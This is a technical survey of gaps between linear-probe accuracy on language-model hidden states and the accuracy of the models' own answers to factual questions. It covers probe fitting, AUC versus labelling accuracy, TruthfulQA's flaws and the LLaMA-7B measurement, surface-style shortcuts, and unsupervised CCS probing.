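# Gaps between probe accuracy and generated-answer accuracy on factual questions

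## How a probe's accuracy and a model's answers are measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a factual question, it computes long lists of numbers to produce an answer, which may be wrong. Researchers can train a small classifier on those numbers, called a probe, to predict whether an answer is correct. The probe is sometimes right when the model's own answer is wrong, and *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference hidden knowledge. If a model holds facts that it fails to write, better methods might bring them out, but the model might also reveal them when nobody wants it to.

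Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cognitive Dissonance* that a probe learns from many labelled examples while the model answers with none, which could explain at least part of the gap. The size of the measured gap also depends on how researchers define accuracy for the probe and for the model, and they use several different definitions.

Probing requires access to a model's internals, so researchers can only probe models whose weights they can obtain. It can also take a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues scored up to about a thousand answers per question, and they say the computation required is why they used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

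### One question, start to finish

One of the questions for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The right answer is Volvo Buses, which made a bus called the B58. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, so the question is more ambiguous than it looks, even though it names Volvo.

The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token using the vectors at that token and earlier ones. The vector at a given layer and token is called a hidden state, written h. In a model of this size, it has a few thousand entries.

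To get the next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. That gives one number per token, a logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token v) = exp(zᵥ) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, spell out what this means for a yes-or-no question. Subtract the matrix row for NO from the row for YES and call the result u. If the model has to choose between those two words, it answers YES when u·h is above zero and NO when it is below. So the model's own answer is already a linear classifier on the hidden state, the same sort of object as a probe, except that u comes from the model's general training and not from a fit to correctness labels. Information can only drop out between the hidden state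 and the answer. The best possible reader of the final hidden state therefore never does worse than the best possible reader of the output, and some gap is what one should expect. (Real probes are not the best possible readers, and they can lose.)

Decoding turns next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, adds it to the input and repeats until the answer ends. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Before the probabilities are computed, the logits are divided by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values flatten them, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often.

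Gemma-2-9B-Instruct gives the complete answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761. Greedy decoding therefore produces "BMW", as would about 760 of 1,000 samples at temperature 1. "Volvo", which Gekhman and colleagues also accept as correct, has a probability of 0.012, so it would appear in about 12 of 1,000.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable full answer because it fixes each token before computing the next. Suppose the most probable first token is "New", at 0.4, and four place names that begin with it have a probability of 0.1 each. Greedy decoding will produce one of those names even if another full answer has a probability of 0.3. Partly for this reason, Gekhman and colleagues regard a single written answer as a poor test of what a model has stored. Rewording the question might change the answer, and a model that writes "NYC" might still rank "New York City" below a wrong city.

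### Fitting a probe

The training data for a probe are question-answer pairs with a label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. *LUMOS* (2026) has a typical recipe. For each question, take one correct answer and one incorrect answer, preferably one that the model itself has produced. Run the question and the answer through the model together, record the hidden state of the last token at every layer, and fit one classifier per layer:

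p(correct) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w is a vector with as many entries as h, and b is a single number. Fitting leaves the model unchanged and chooses w and b to make p high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones. It does this by minimising the average of −log p for correct answers and −log(1 − p) for incorrect ones, usually with a penalty that keeps w small. The researcher then keeps the layer whose probe does best on a separate development set.

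The choice of incorrect examples can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed w without fitting, as the average over fifty questions of the hidden state for the correct answer minus the hidden states for wrong answers. With Gemma-2-2B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, this direction picked the right option 66.5% of the time. When they subtracted the hidden state for an empty answer instead, the resulting direction was right 27.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, because it mostly reflects whether any answer is present.

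Since w has thousands of entries, a probe can fit its training questions very well and fail on new ones, so it has to be tested on unseen questions. All hidden states from one question also have to stay on the same side of the split, because hidden states from one stretch of text resemble each other closely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe fitted on the other four. Factual questions can still leak answers across such a split. For example, a training question about a woman's husband gives away the answer to a test question about that man's wife, so Gekhman and colleagues filtered out such reversed questions.

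Each answer must also be labelled correct or incorrect. The easiest way is to check for an exact match with the gold answer, the correct answer recorded in the dataset, but this misses paraphrases. Gekhman and colleagues checked by hand and found that exact matching recognised only about 19 to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the kind of question. They instead used a larger language model as a judge, which recognised practically all the correct answers. At least 90% of the answers it accepted were right.

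### Which token to read

A long answer contains many tokens, and a probe reads the hidden state at one of them. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the choice of token makes a large difference to the probe's accuracy. They let four open models answer freely with greedy decoding and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Earlier work had usually read the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad and colleagues tried the exact answer tokens, the ones that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". When simple matching could not find these tokens, they used a language model to extract them.

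The measure is the AUC (area under the ROC curve, also AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, not their scale. On TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the exact answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct the gain was smaller, from 0.81 to 0.83. Middle to late layers tended to work best.

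Using only the exact answer tokens also improves scores that don't rely on hidden states. One simple method uses the lowest logit in the answer as a sign of doubt. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, its score rose from 0.63 over the whole answer to 0.75 over the exact answer tokens. The probe scored 0.85 using the exact answer tokens, so its advantage shrinks from 0.22 to 0.10 when both methods use the same tokens. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from the choice of tokens.

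### Scores from the output alone

A fair comparison needs scores for the same candidate answers that use only output probabilities. The literature calls these external scores, and scores from hidden states internal ones. The most direct external score is the answer likelihood, the probability that the model writes answer a, with tokens a₁ to aₙ, when it gets question q:

P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

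Every extra token multiplies the product by a number of at most 1, so long answers do badly. The length-normalised form corrects for this by taking the n-th root, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

Pₙₒᵣₘ(a|q) = P(a|q)^(1/n)

P(True) works differently. The researcher shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and offers the letter A for "correct" and B for "incorrect". In Gekhman and colleagues' version the score compares just those two letters:

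P(True) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

This score still counts as external because it comes from output probabilities, but it measures how the model evaluates an answer rather than how likely the model is to generate it. The two can differ widely, as the scores for the Volvo question show.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Answer likelihood | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
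| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Correct-incorrect pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model almost never writes "Volvo Buses", but when asked whether that answer is correct, it endorses it at 0.980. It endorses the incorrect answer "BMW Group" just as strongly. Length normalisation makes the ranking slightly worse, because it raises the longer "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". Only the probe ranks both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", highest. Gekhman and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

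### Four things called accuracy

The same table yields four different verdicts, and papers use the word "accuracy" for all of them.

| Quantity | What counts as a success | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling single answers | The answer gets the right label, true or false | 50% if correct and incorrect answers are equally common |
| Ranking answers to one question | A correct answer scores above an incorrect one | 50% of pairs |
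| Picking the top answer | The highest-scoring candidate is correct | The share of candidates that are correct: 25% for one in four |
| Writing a correct answer | The model's own text is correct | 50% for yes-or-no questions, 25% for four options, near 0 for open questions |

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe labels all six Volvo candidates false, which is right for four of them. P(True) accepts four candidates, two of them wrongly, so it also labels four out of six correctly. The probe is better at ranking. It orders all eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly, while P(True) orders five correctly. Gekhman and colleagues call the share of correctly ordered pairs K, and define K* as 1 when every pair is correctly ordered and 0 otherwise. When each score is used to pick the top answer, the probe picks "Volvo Buses", the answer likelihood picks "BMW", and P(True) has a tie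 between a right answer and a wrong one. The model also produces "BMW" when it generates an answer itself.

In the answers that Gekhman and colleagues sampled, incorrect ones outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, so a classifier that labels every answer incorrect would be right more than 98% of the time. AUC and pairwise ranking avoid this problem. When a probe picks the top answer, the chance level depends on the list of candidates. Two of the six Volvo candidates are correct, so a random pick succeeds a third of the time. Some probes for multiple-choice questions pick an option directly instead of scoring each candidate. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one such classifier to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose. The second is more accurate, often above 90%.

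For written answers to open questions, chance accuracy is higher when the answers are easier to guess. Gekhman and colleagues avoided questions about capitals, of which there are only about 200, and asked about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers.

Comparing a probe's AUC with the accuracy of a model's written answers can make the gap look misleadingly large. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems, half with a valid conclusion and half with a corrupted one. The model answered YES to every one, so it scored exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.964, but AUC measures how well the probe ranks the problems, not how many it labels correctly. At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe labelled 89.8% of the problems correctly, about 40 points more than the model's written answers. The model's own preference for YES over NO, the u·h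 from above, ranked the problems with an AUC of 0.887, less than 0.08 below the probe's.

### Flagging an error without having the answer

A probe can be good at predicting a model's mistakes without being able to identify the right answer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on hidden states recorded after the question and before the first token of the answer, to predict whether the coming answer would be correct. The probes worked on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and those trained on trivia questions also worked on other knowledge datasets. But such a probe only predicts whether the model gets that kind of question right. It gives every candidate answer to a question the same score, so it can't be used to choose between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW".

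Orgad and colleagues' error-detection test uses one greedy answer per question. Every pair of answers compared in the AUC therefore comes from two different questions, so a probe can do well just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Their figures suggest how well a probe can do from question difficulty alone. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the probe at the end of the question, before any answer exists, had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the answer.

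*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are correct, and all ten score 1. One answer to the hard question is correct, and all ten score 0. Pooling the twenty answers gives 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18, which count as half, and scores lower in one. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, so the score is useless for choosing between answers to the same question.

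*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) drew ten answers per question. Its probe ranked answers to the same question by correctness well above chance, though on every dataset its AUC was lower than when answers to all questions were pooled. How often the model repeated an answer was about as good a guide to whether it was correct.

If researchers train a probe on a model's answers without selecting among them, most correct answers will come from questions the model can handle and most incorrect ones from questions it cannot. The probe may then learn to recognize easy questions rather than correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained only on questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. They paired each greedy answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at temperature 2, so that question difficulty was the same for both labels. They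 justified this design by reasoning and did not test whether training on unselected answers works worse.

None of this matters much for a yes-or-no question, because ruling out one answer leaves only the other. But for the Volvo question, a probe that correctly rejects "BMW" still hasn't identified the right manufacturer.

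## Questions built on common misconceptions

On some questions, people write the wrong answer more often than the right one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked the largest version of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, and it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Their benchmark, *TruthfulQA*, contains 817 questions of this sort in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. In 2023, researchers used it for an early measurement of the gap between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, and the gap was very large. Later work found several flaws in the benchmark, some of which inflate a probe's accuracy.

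### Why imitating people produces false answers

Language models learn by predicting the next token of text that people wrote. Lin and colleagues distinguish two ways this can lead to a false answer. The first is that the model hasn't learned enough from its training text, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 instead of 152,643. A better model should make this kind of mistake less often. The second is that the training text itself often contains the false answer. People often write that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, so a model that predicts their text well gives that answer a high probability. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, and they expected larger models to produce more of them.

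In 2021 tests on the TruthfulQA benchmark, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model wrote only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. A mid-sized version wrote that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and only the largest repeated the superstition that you would have seven years of bad luck.

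Lin and colleagues wrote all the questions themselves. They tested the first batch on the largest GPT-3 and removed the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 using what they had learned, without testing them. So more than half of the questions are in the benchmark because a model's written answers to them were wrong at least some of the time. Nobody filtered the questions by probe errors, so the selection alone should widen the gap, at least for models that make the same mistakes as GPT-3.

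An answer counts as true if it avoids stating anything false, so "I have no comment" counts as a true answer to every question. Lin and colleagues therefore also judge whether an answer is informative. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers to 94% of a sample of questions, and true and informative answers to 87%. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, scored 58% and 21%. An outside checker who saw one true and one false reference answer to each of 100 questions disagreed with the labels on 7.

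### The 2023 measurement on LLaMA-7B

Each question has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) paired each answer with its question and ran the resulting 5,918 labelled pairs through LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta.

Li and colleagues probed individual attention heads rather than the whole hidden state. These heads collect information from earlier tokens and add it to the hidden state. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and a head's output at one token is a vector of 128 numbers. For each of the 1,024 heads, they fitted a linear probe to this vector at the last token of the answer, using a random four fifths of the pairs, and measured its accuracy on the rest. Probes on many heads did no better than guessing. The best, on the 18th head in the 14th layer, labelled 83.3% of the answers correctly,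 and a single probe on the outputs of all the heads together reached 84.4%.

The model's own answers were much worse. Li and colleagues generated these answers with greedy decoding and graded them with a fine-tuned GPT-3. They also ran a multiple-choice test, where the model is correct if it gives the true option a higher probability than any false one. The table compares each result with the score possible with no knowledge.

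| Measurement on LLaMA-7B | Result | Score without any knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Best single head labels an answer true or false | 83.3% | 56%, by always saying "false" |
| All heads together label an answer | 84.4% | 56%, by always saying "false" |
| Model writes a true answer | 31.6% | 100%, by always writing "I have no comment" |
| Model's answers are true and informative | 30.5% | near 0, by always writing "I have no comment" |
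| True option is the most probable one | 25.7% | roughly 20%, by picking at random |

Li and colleagues describe the gap as "a full 40% difference between probe accuracy and generation accuracy". Neither the main text nor the appendices give the two accuracies behind this figure. Subtracting the published results for written answers and multiple choice from the probe accuracy of 83.3% gives gaps of 52 to 58 points, which are larger than the stated 40.

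### Checking the comparison

A classifier that labels every answer false is right about 56% of the time, because there are more false answers than true ones. That is a higher baseline than the 50% Li and colleagues give for random guessing, and it reduces the best head's lead from 33 points to 27.

The random split of question-answer pairs that Li and colleagues describe is a more serious problem, because it puts answers to the same question in both the training and test data. A question has about seven answers on average, so a typical test answer has about five labelled answers to the same question in the training data. Many of these answers are also paraphrases of each other. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and its false answers include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. A probe trained on one of these labelled as false can reject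 the other because the two are so similar. Li and colleagues kept whole questions apart when they tested ways of changing the model's answers, so they could have done the same here. Their results don't show how much accuracy the probe would lose under a split by question.

The best of the 1,024 heads was also chosen using the same data used to measure its accuracy, which favours heads that scored well by chance. The effect is probably small, because the test set has nearly 1,200 pairs and chance moves a head's accuracy by only a point or two. The probe on all the heads, which involved no such choice, also scored slightly higher than the best head.

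The probe and the model didn't get the same input, either. For the written answers, Li and colleagues put a standard prompt before the question, with six example questions and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. For the probe they used only the question and the answer. The probe also learned from about 4,700 labelled examples from the benchmark, while the model had none. (Labelled examples in the prompt make LLaMA-7B's answers more truthful too, as does shifting the heads' outputs in the directions that separate true answers from false ones.)

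The results are also in different units: the probe labels single answers, while the multiple-choice test needs a true answer to rank first. A simple model converts between them. Suppose that the probe's scores for true answers and for false answers form two bell curves of equal width, and that their centres lie d standard deviations apart. Put the cut-off halfway between the centres. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

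share labelled correctly = Φ(d/2)

An accuracy of 83.3% gives d/2 = 0.966, so d is about 1.93. The difference between one true and one false score has a standard deviation of √2, so the true answer scores higher with probability Φ(d/√2), which is 0.91. For four false answers, take a true answer with score x, measured from the centre of the false curve. It beats each false answer with probability Φ(x), and all four with probability Φ(x)⁴. Averaging over the possible scores of the true answer gives

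P(true answer ranks first of five) = ∫ Φ(x)⁴ φ(x − d) dx ≈ 0.77

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Here is the same calculation for other accuracies.

| Answers labelled correctly | True answer beats one false answer | True answer beats four false answers |
|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | 91% | 77% |
| 75% | 83% | 61% |
| 65% | 71% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |

A probe that labels 83.3% of answers correctly should pick the true answer out of five roughly 77% of the time. It would label all five correctly only about 40% of the time (0.833⁵), but to pick the true answer it just has to score that answer above the other four. The model's multiple-choice score is 25.7%, so the gap is still about 51 points.

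This calculation treats the five scores as independent. Paraphrased false answers probably get similar scores, which would make it easier for the true answer to outscore them all, so 77% may be too low for a probe with this accuracy. The split probably makes the accuracy too high. But for the probe to drop to 25.7%, its labelling accuracy would have to fall to about 55%, and the split alone seems unlikely to account for that much.

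The multiple-choice score is also biased against longer answers. It uses the answer likelihood, which falls with every extra token, and the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be slightly longer than the false ones. Some of the 51 points may reflect answer length more than what the model has learned.

### Picking the true answer without the question

A probe might reach high accuracy without using any factual information stored in the model if true and false answers differ in other recognizable ways, as they did in the original multiple-choice version. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that when several false options mean the same thing, picking the odd one out identifies the true one.

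In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a version of the benchmark with two options per question. They chose each false option by hand to express the misconception, and kept it close to the true one in format and length where they could. Scores on the old and new versions were closely correlated across models, which they took as evidence that models had not relied much on a shortcut in the old version. They also observed that nearly all models scored higher with two options, and argued that the extra options therefore weren't helping. This second argument is weak because having only two options raises the expected score from random guessing to 50%.

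The new version has a similar but milder problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long the words are and how often they repeat. They fitted a logistic regression to these features, keeping both answers to a question on the same side of the split. Using no information from the questions, it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. Most of this comes from negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Without the count of negations, accuracy falls to 62.5%.

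If a question assumes something false, the correct answer will often be some form of "no", as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, so this pattern isn't entirely a mistake in the benchmark. But a probe can learn to detect a "no" without learning anything about the subject of the question, such as mirrors.

The bell-curve conversion above can overestimate AUC by several points. For the six-feature classifier, it turns a labelling accuracy of 68.9% into an AUC of 0.76, but the measured AUC is 0.715. Using the measured AUC, the same calculation implies that such a classifier would rank a true answer above four false ones about 43% of the time. If true and false answers differ on the surface as much in the five-option version as in the two-option version, counting negations and words would easily beat LLaMA-7B's 25.7%.

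Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger classifier in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on half of the two-option questions, showing it only the options. On the other half, also without seeing the questions, it picked the true option 83% of the time. The 83.3% for LLaMA-7B's best head measures accuracy at labelling single answers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Picking the right one of two 83% of the time corresponds to labelling about 75% of single answers correctly. By that estimate, a classifier can achieve most of the LLaMA-7B probe's improvement over chance without reading the question.

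It is unclear how much of the 83% is due to style. Many of the answers are full sentences that repeat the question, such as "If you smash a mirror, nothing in particular happens". Someone who knows the relevant fact can judge that answer without seeing the question, and Qwen3-4B may have done so.

Namjoo and colleagues tested more directly what such classifiers learn. They had a language model write 131 new questions about the same misconceptions, but with the style of the answers reversed, so that the false answers were longer and had the negations and hedging, while the true ones were short, positive statements. Another 131 questions covered neutral factual topics, with answers written naturally. They then trained probes on the two-option TruthfulQA and tested them on both sets. The last column of the table shows results for probes trained on a cleaned version of the benchmark, which keeps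 476 of the 790 pairs, chosen so that the six features are almost useless.

| Classifier trained on TruthfulQA | Natural answers | Reversed style | Reversed style, after training on the cleaned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama-3.2-3B | 63.4% | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| Probe on Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Probe on SmolLM2-1.7B | 64.1% | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.9% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
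| Probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-3B | 66.4% | 58.8% | 63.4% |
| Six surface features only | 59.5% | 0% | 0% |

Guessing would give 50% in every column. The Llama-3.2-3B probe picked the false answer almost three-quarters of the time when the style was reversed, so it had learned the style at least as well as the facts. Training on the cleaned version raised its accuracy, though it stayed below 50%. The smaller amount of data doesn't explain the improvement, because training on a random selection of 476 pairs gave 24.2%.

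The column for natural answers is just as unfavorable to the probes, which beat the six surface features by only 2 to 8 points. With 131 questions, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. These questions are on different topics from the training data, so some loss of accuracy is expected. All six models are also small, and the probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B held up fairly well under reversed style. Still, a probe trained on TruthfulQA should do better than this if it mostly measured whether an answer is true.

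### Newer probes, and what happens outside the benchmark

The comparison on LLaMA-7B used two different tasks, labelling answers and writing them. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead had every method label TruthfulQA answers as correct or incorrect. They used LLaMA2-7b-chat, a later Meta model tuned for conversation. They then applied the methods to eight other datasets, covering trivia and science questions, summaries and sentence completion, with a probe trained only on TruthfulQA.

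| Method, with LLaMA2-7b-chat | TruthfulQA | Average of eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Probe from the difference between average true and false answers | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model to judge answers | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 63.0% | 63.3% |
| Cut-off on the probability of the answer | 56.0% | not reported |

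On TruthfulQA, the probe beats the model's own judgement by 19 points and the answer's probability by 26. These gaps are much smaller than the 52 to 58 points for LLaMA-7B, although both the models and the tasks differ. They are also a fairer comparison, because here all the methods perform the same task on the same text.

On the other datasets, the probe's accuracy falls from 82% to 54%, barely better than guessing, while the model's own judgement is as good as before and now beats the probe. A direction in the hidden states that separates true from false in general should not lose this much accuracy when the topic and format change. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA overfits to that dataset. They leave open the possibility of a general direction, because training on 41 datasets at once raised average accuracy on the same eight datasets to about 70%,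 against 65% for the model's own judgement.

Switching datasets changes many things at once, so a closer test keeps the questions and replaces the answers. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B, another open model from Meta, answer each TruthfulQA question ten times in full sentences. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, judged which answers were correct. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly about half the time, on the assumption that the model has some information about the fact in those cases but doesn't reliably write it. This left 842 statements by Llama 2 and 331 by OPT. Each model had generated both its true and its false statements, so a probe could no longer benefit from the way Lin and colleagues had phrased their reference answers.

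The probes failed when trained on half of the statements and tested on the other half, with accuracy between 47.7% and 53.5% depending on the model, layer and split. Servedio and colleagues also trained probes on an older collection of simple true and false sentences about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. On that collection, probes using the hidden states of Llama 2's best layer labelled 83% of the sentences correctly, even on topics left out of the training. On the TruthfulQA statements, the probes for the two models scored between 45.5% and 56.6%.

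Despite this result, the hidden states may still contain something useful. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers and more than a million weights, and for Llama 2 it had only about 420 statements to learn from. Labels from GPT-4o mini will sometimes be wrong, particularly on questions designed to mislead. The selection also leaves out every fact that the model reliably gets right, where its hidden states might separate true from false more clearly. More data doesn't seem to help much, though. Servedio and colleagues used Llama 2 to make nearly 5,000 statements from TriviaQA in the same way, and accuracy at the best layer averaged 59%.

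These statements are close to the ones a probe would have to handle if it were used to correct a model, namely the model's own answers to questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The accuracies of 82 and 83% come from answers that people wrote for a benchmark, so they can't be taken as a probe's accuracy on what a model writes.

### How newer models score

LLaMA-7B was a weak model for this test even in 2023. Li and colleagues report that the share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size across the LLaMA family, from 29% with 7 billion parameters to 41% with 13 billion, 48% with 33 billion and 53% with 65 billion. This reversed the tendency Lin and colleagues had found two years earlier for larger models to do worse. Further training also helped. Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA-7B, gave true answers to 55.6% of the questions, 24 percentage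 points more than the original.

By January 2025, Evans and colleagues judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, was probably close to human performance on the two-option version. They had to estimate this because the human score of 94% is for written answers and they had no human baseline for two options. All the open models they tested still had room for improvement. They attribute part of the progress to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because models without it score substantially lower than chat models of similar general ability.

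More recent public scores are a poor guide to how the best models perform. In May 2026 the top entry on the leaderboard that Namjoo and colleagues consulted was Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, a small model from IBM, at 66.9%. In September, according to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, the six-feature classifier's 68.9% exceeded the scores of 16 of the 18 models listed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about two years old, and much stronger models have followed it, so the leaderboard almost certainly lacks the models that would do best. All the probe results on TruthfulQA above come from open models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

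## Yes-or-no and two-option questions

When a probe and a model choose between the same two answers, their accuracies are directly comparable. Guessing gives 50% for both, as long as each answer is right equally often. Researchers usually count the answer the model gives the higher probability as its choice, rather than having it write freely. Most gaps measured this way are a few percentage points. The largest come from tests where the model's accuracy is close to guessing or its choices heavily favor one option.

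### A direction found without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) set out to build a probe that needs no correctness labels, because people can't label answers they can't check. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they make one text with the answer "Yes" and another with the answer "No", and record the hidden state of the last token in each. The two hidden states differ partly because the texts end in different words. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" hidden state, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns the two results into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true.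 Fitting minimises the average over all questions of

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is near zero. A pair of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, a pair of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and a pair of zeros has a loss of 1.

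The loss separates the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on each test set and kept the more accurate one, so the accuracy can't fall below 50%. On 400 questions, the usual size of their test sets, random guessing would average about 52% under this rule.

The experiments covered six models and ten datasets, with about nine prompts per dataset. The averages below leave out T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. The models' own choices reflect a threshold correction that makes a model give each of the two answers half the time.

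| Model | Model's own choice | CCS | Difference | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | −2.2 | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | +2.2 | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | +5.7 | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | +12.7 | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | +1.7 | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | +4.0 | 83.7% |

The average advantage of 4 points depends heavily on T5 and would be just under 2 points without it. The probe trained with labels leads by 16.5 points, but it used about 600 labelled examples per dataset, while the model's own choices used none.

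Most of these datasets also provide little evidence about stored facts. Their tasks are to judge whether a review is positive, identify what a news article is about, or decide whether one sentence follows from another. Even in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each question comes with a passage that contains the answer.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's hidden states seem to contain answers that are missing from its output. The unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the false answers in it, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models. CCS kept its accuracy only in UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. In the decoder,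 which produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

CCS depends less on logical consistency than its name suggests. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the loss in turn, using Llama-2-7B and a slightly different version of the second term. On five datasets where the full method reached 87 to 100% accuracy, the second term alone reached 81 to 100%, and the consistency term alone only 60 to 70%. They found that the second term steers the probe towards directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. Such a direction will probably track truth if the paired texts differ mainly in truth, but it may track some other conspicuous difference if there is one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises the same objection. With Llama-2-7B, CCS reached 99% on simple statements about cities but only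 54% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

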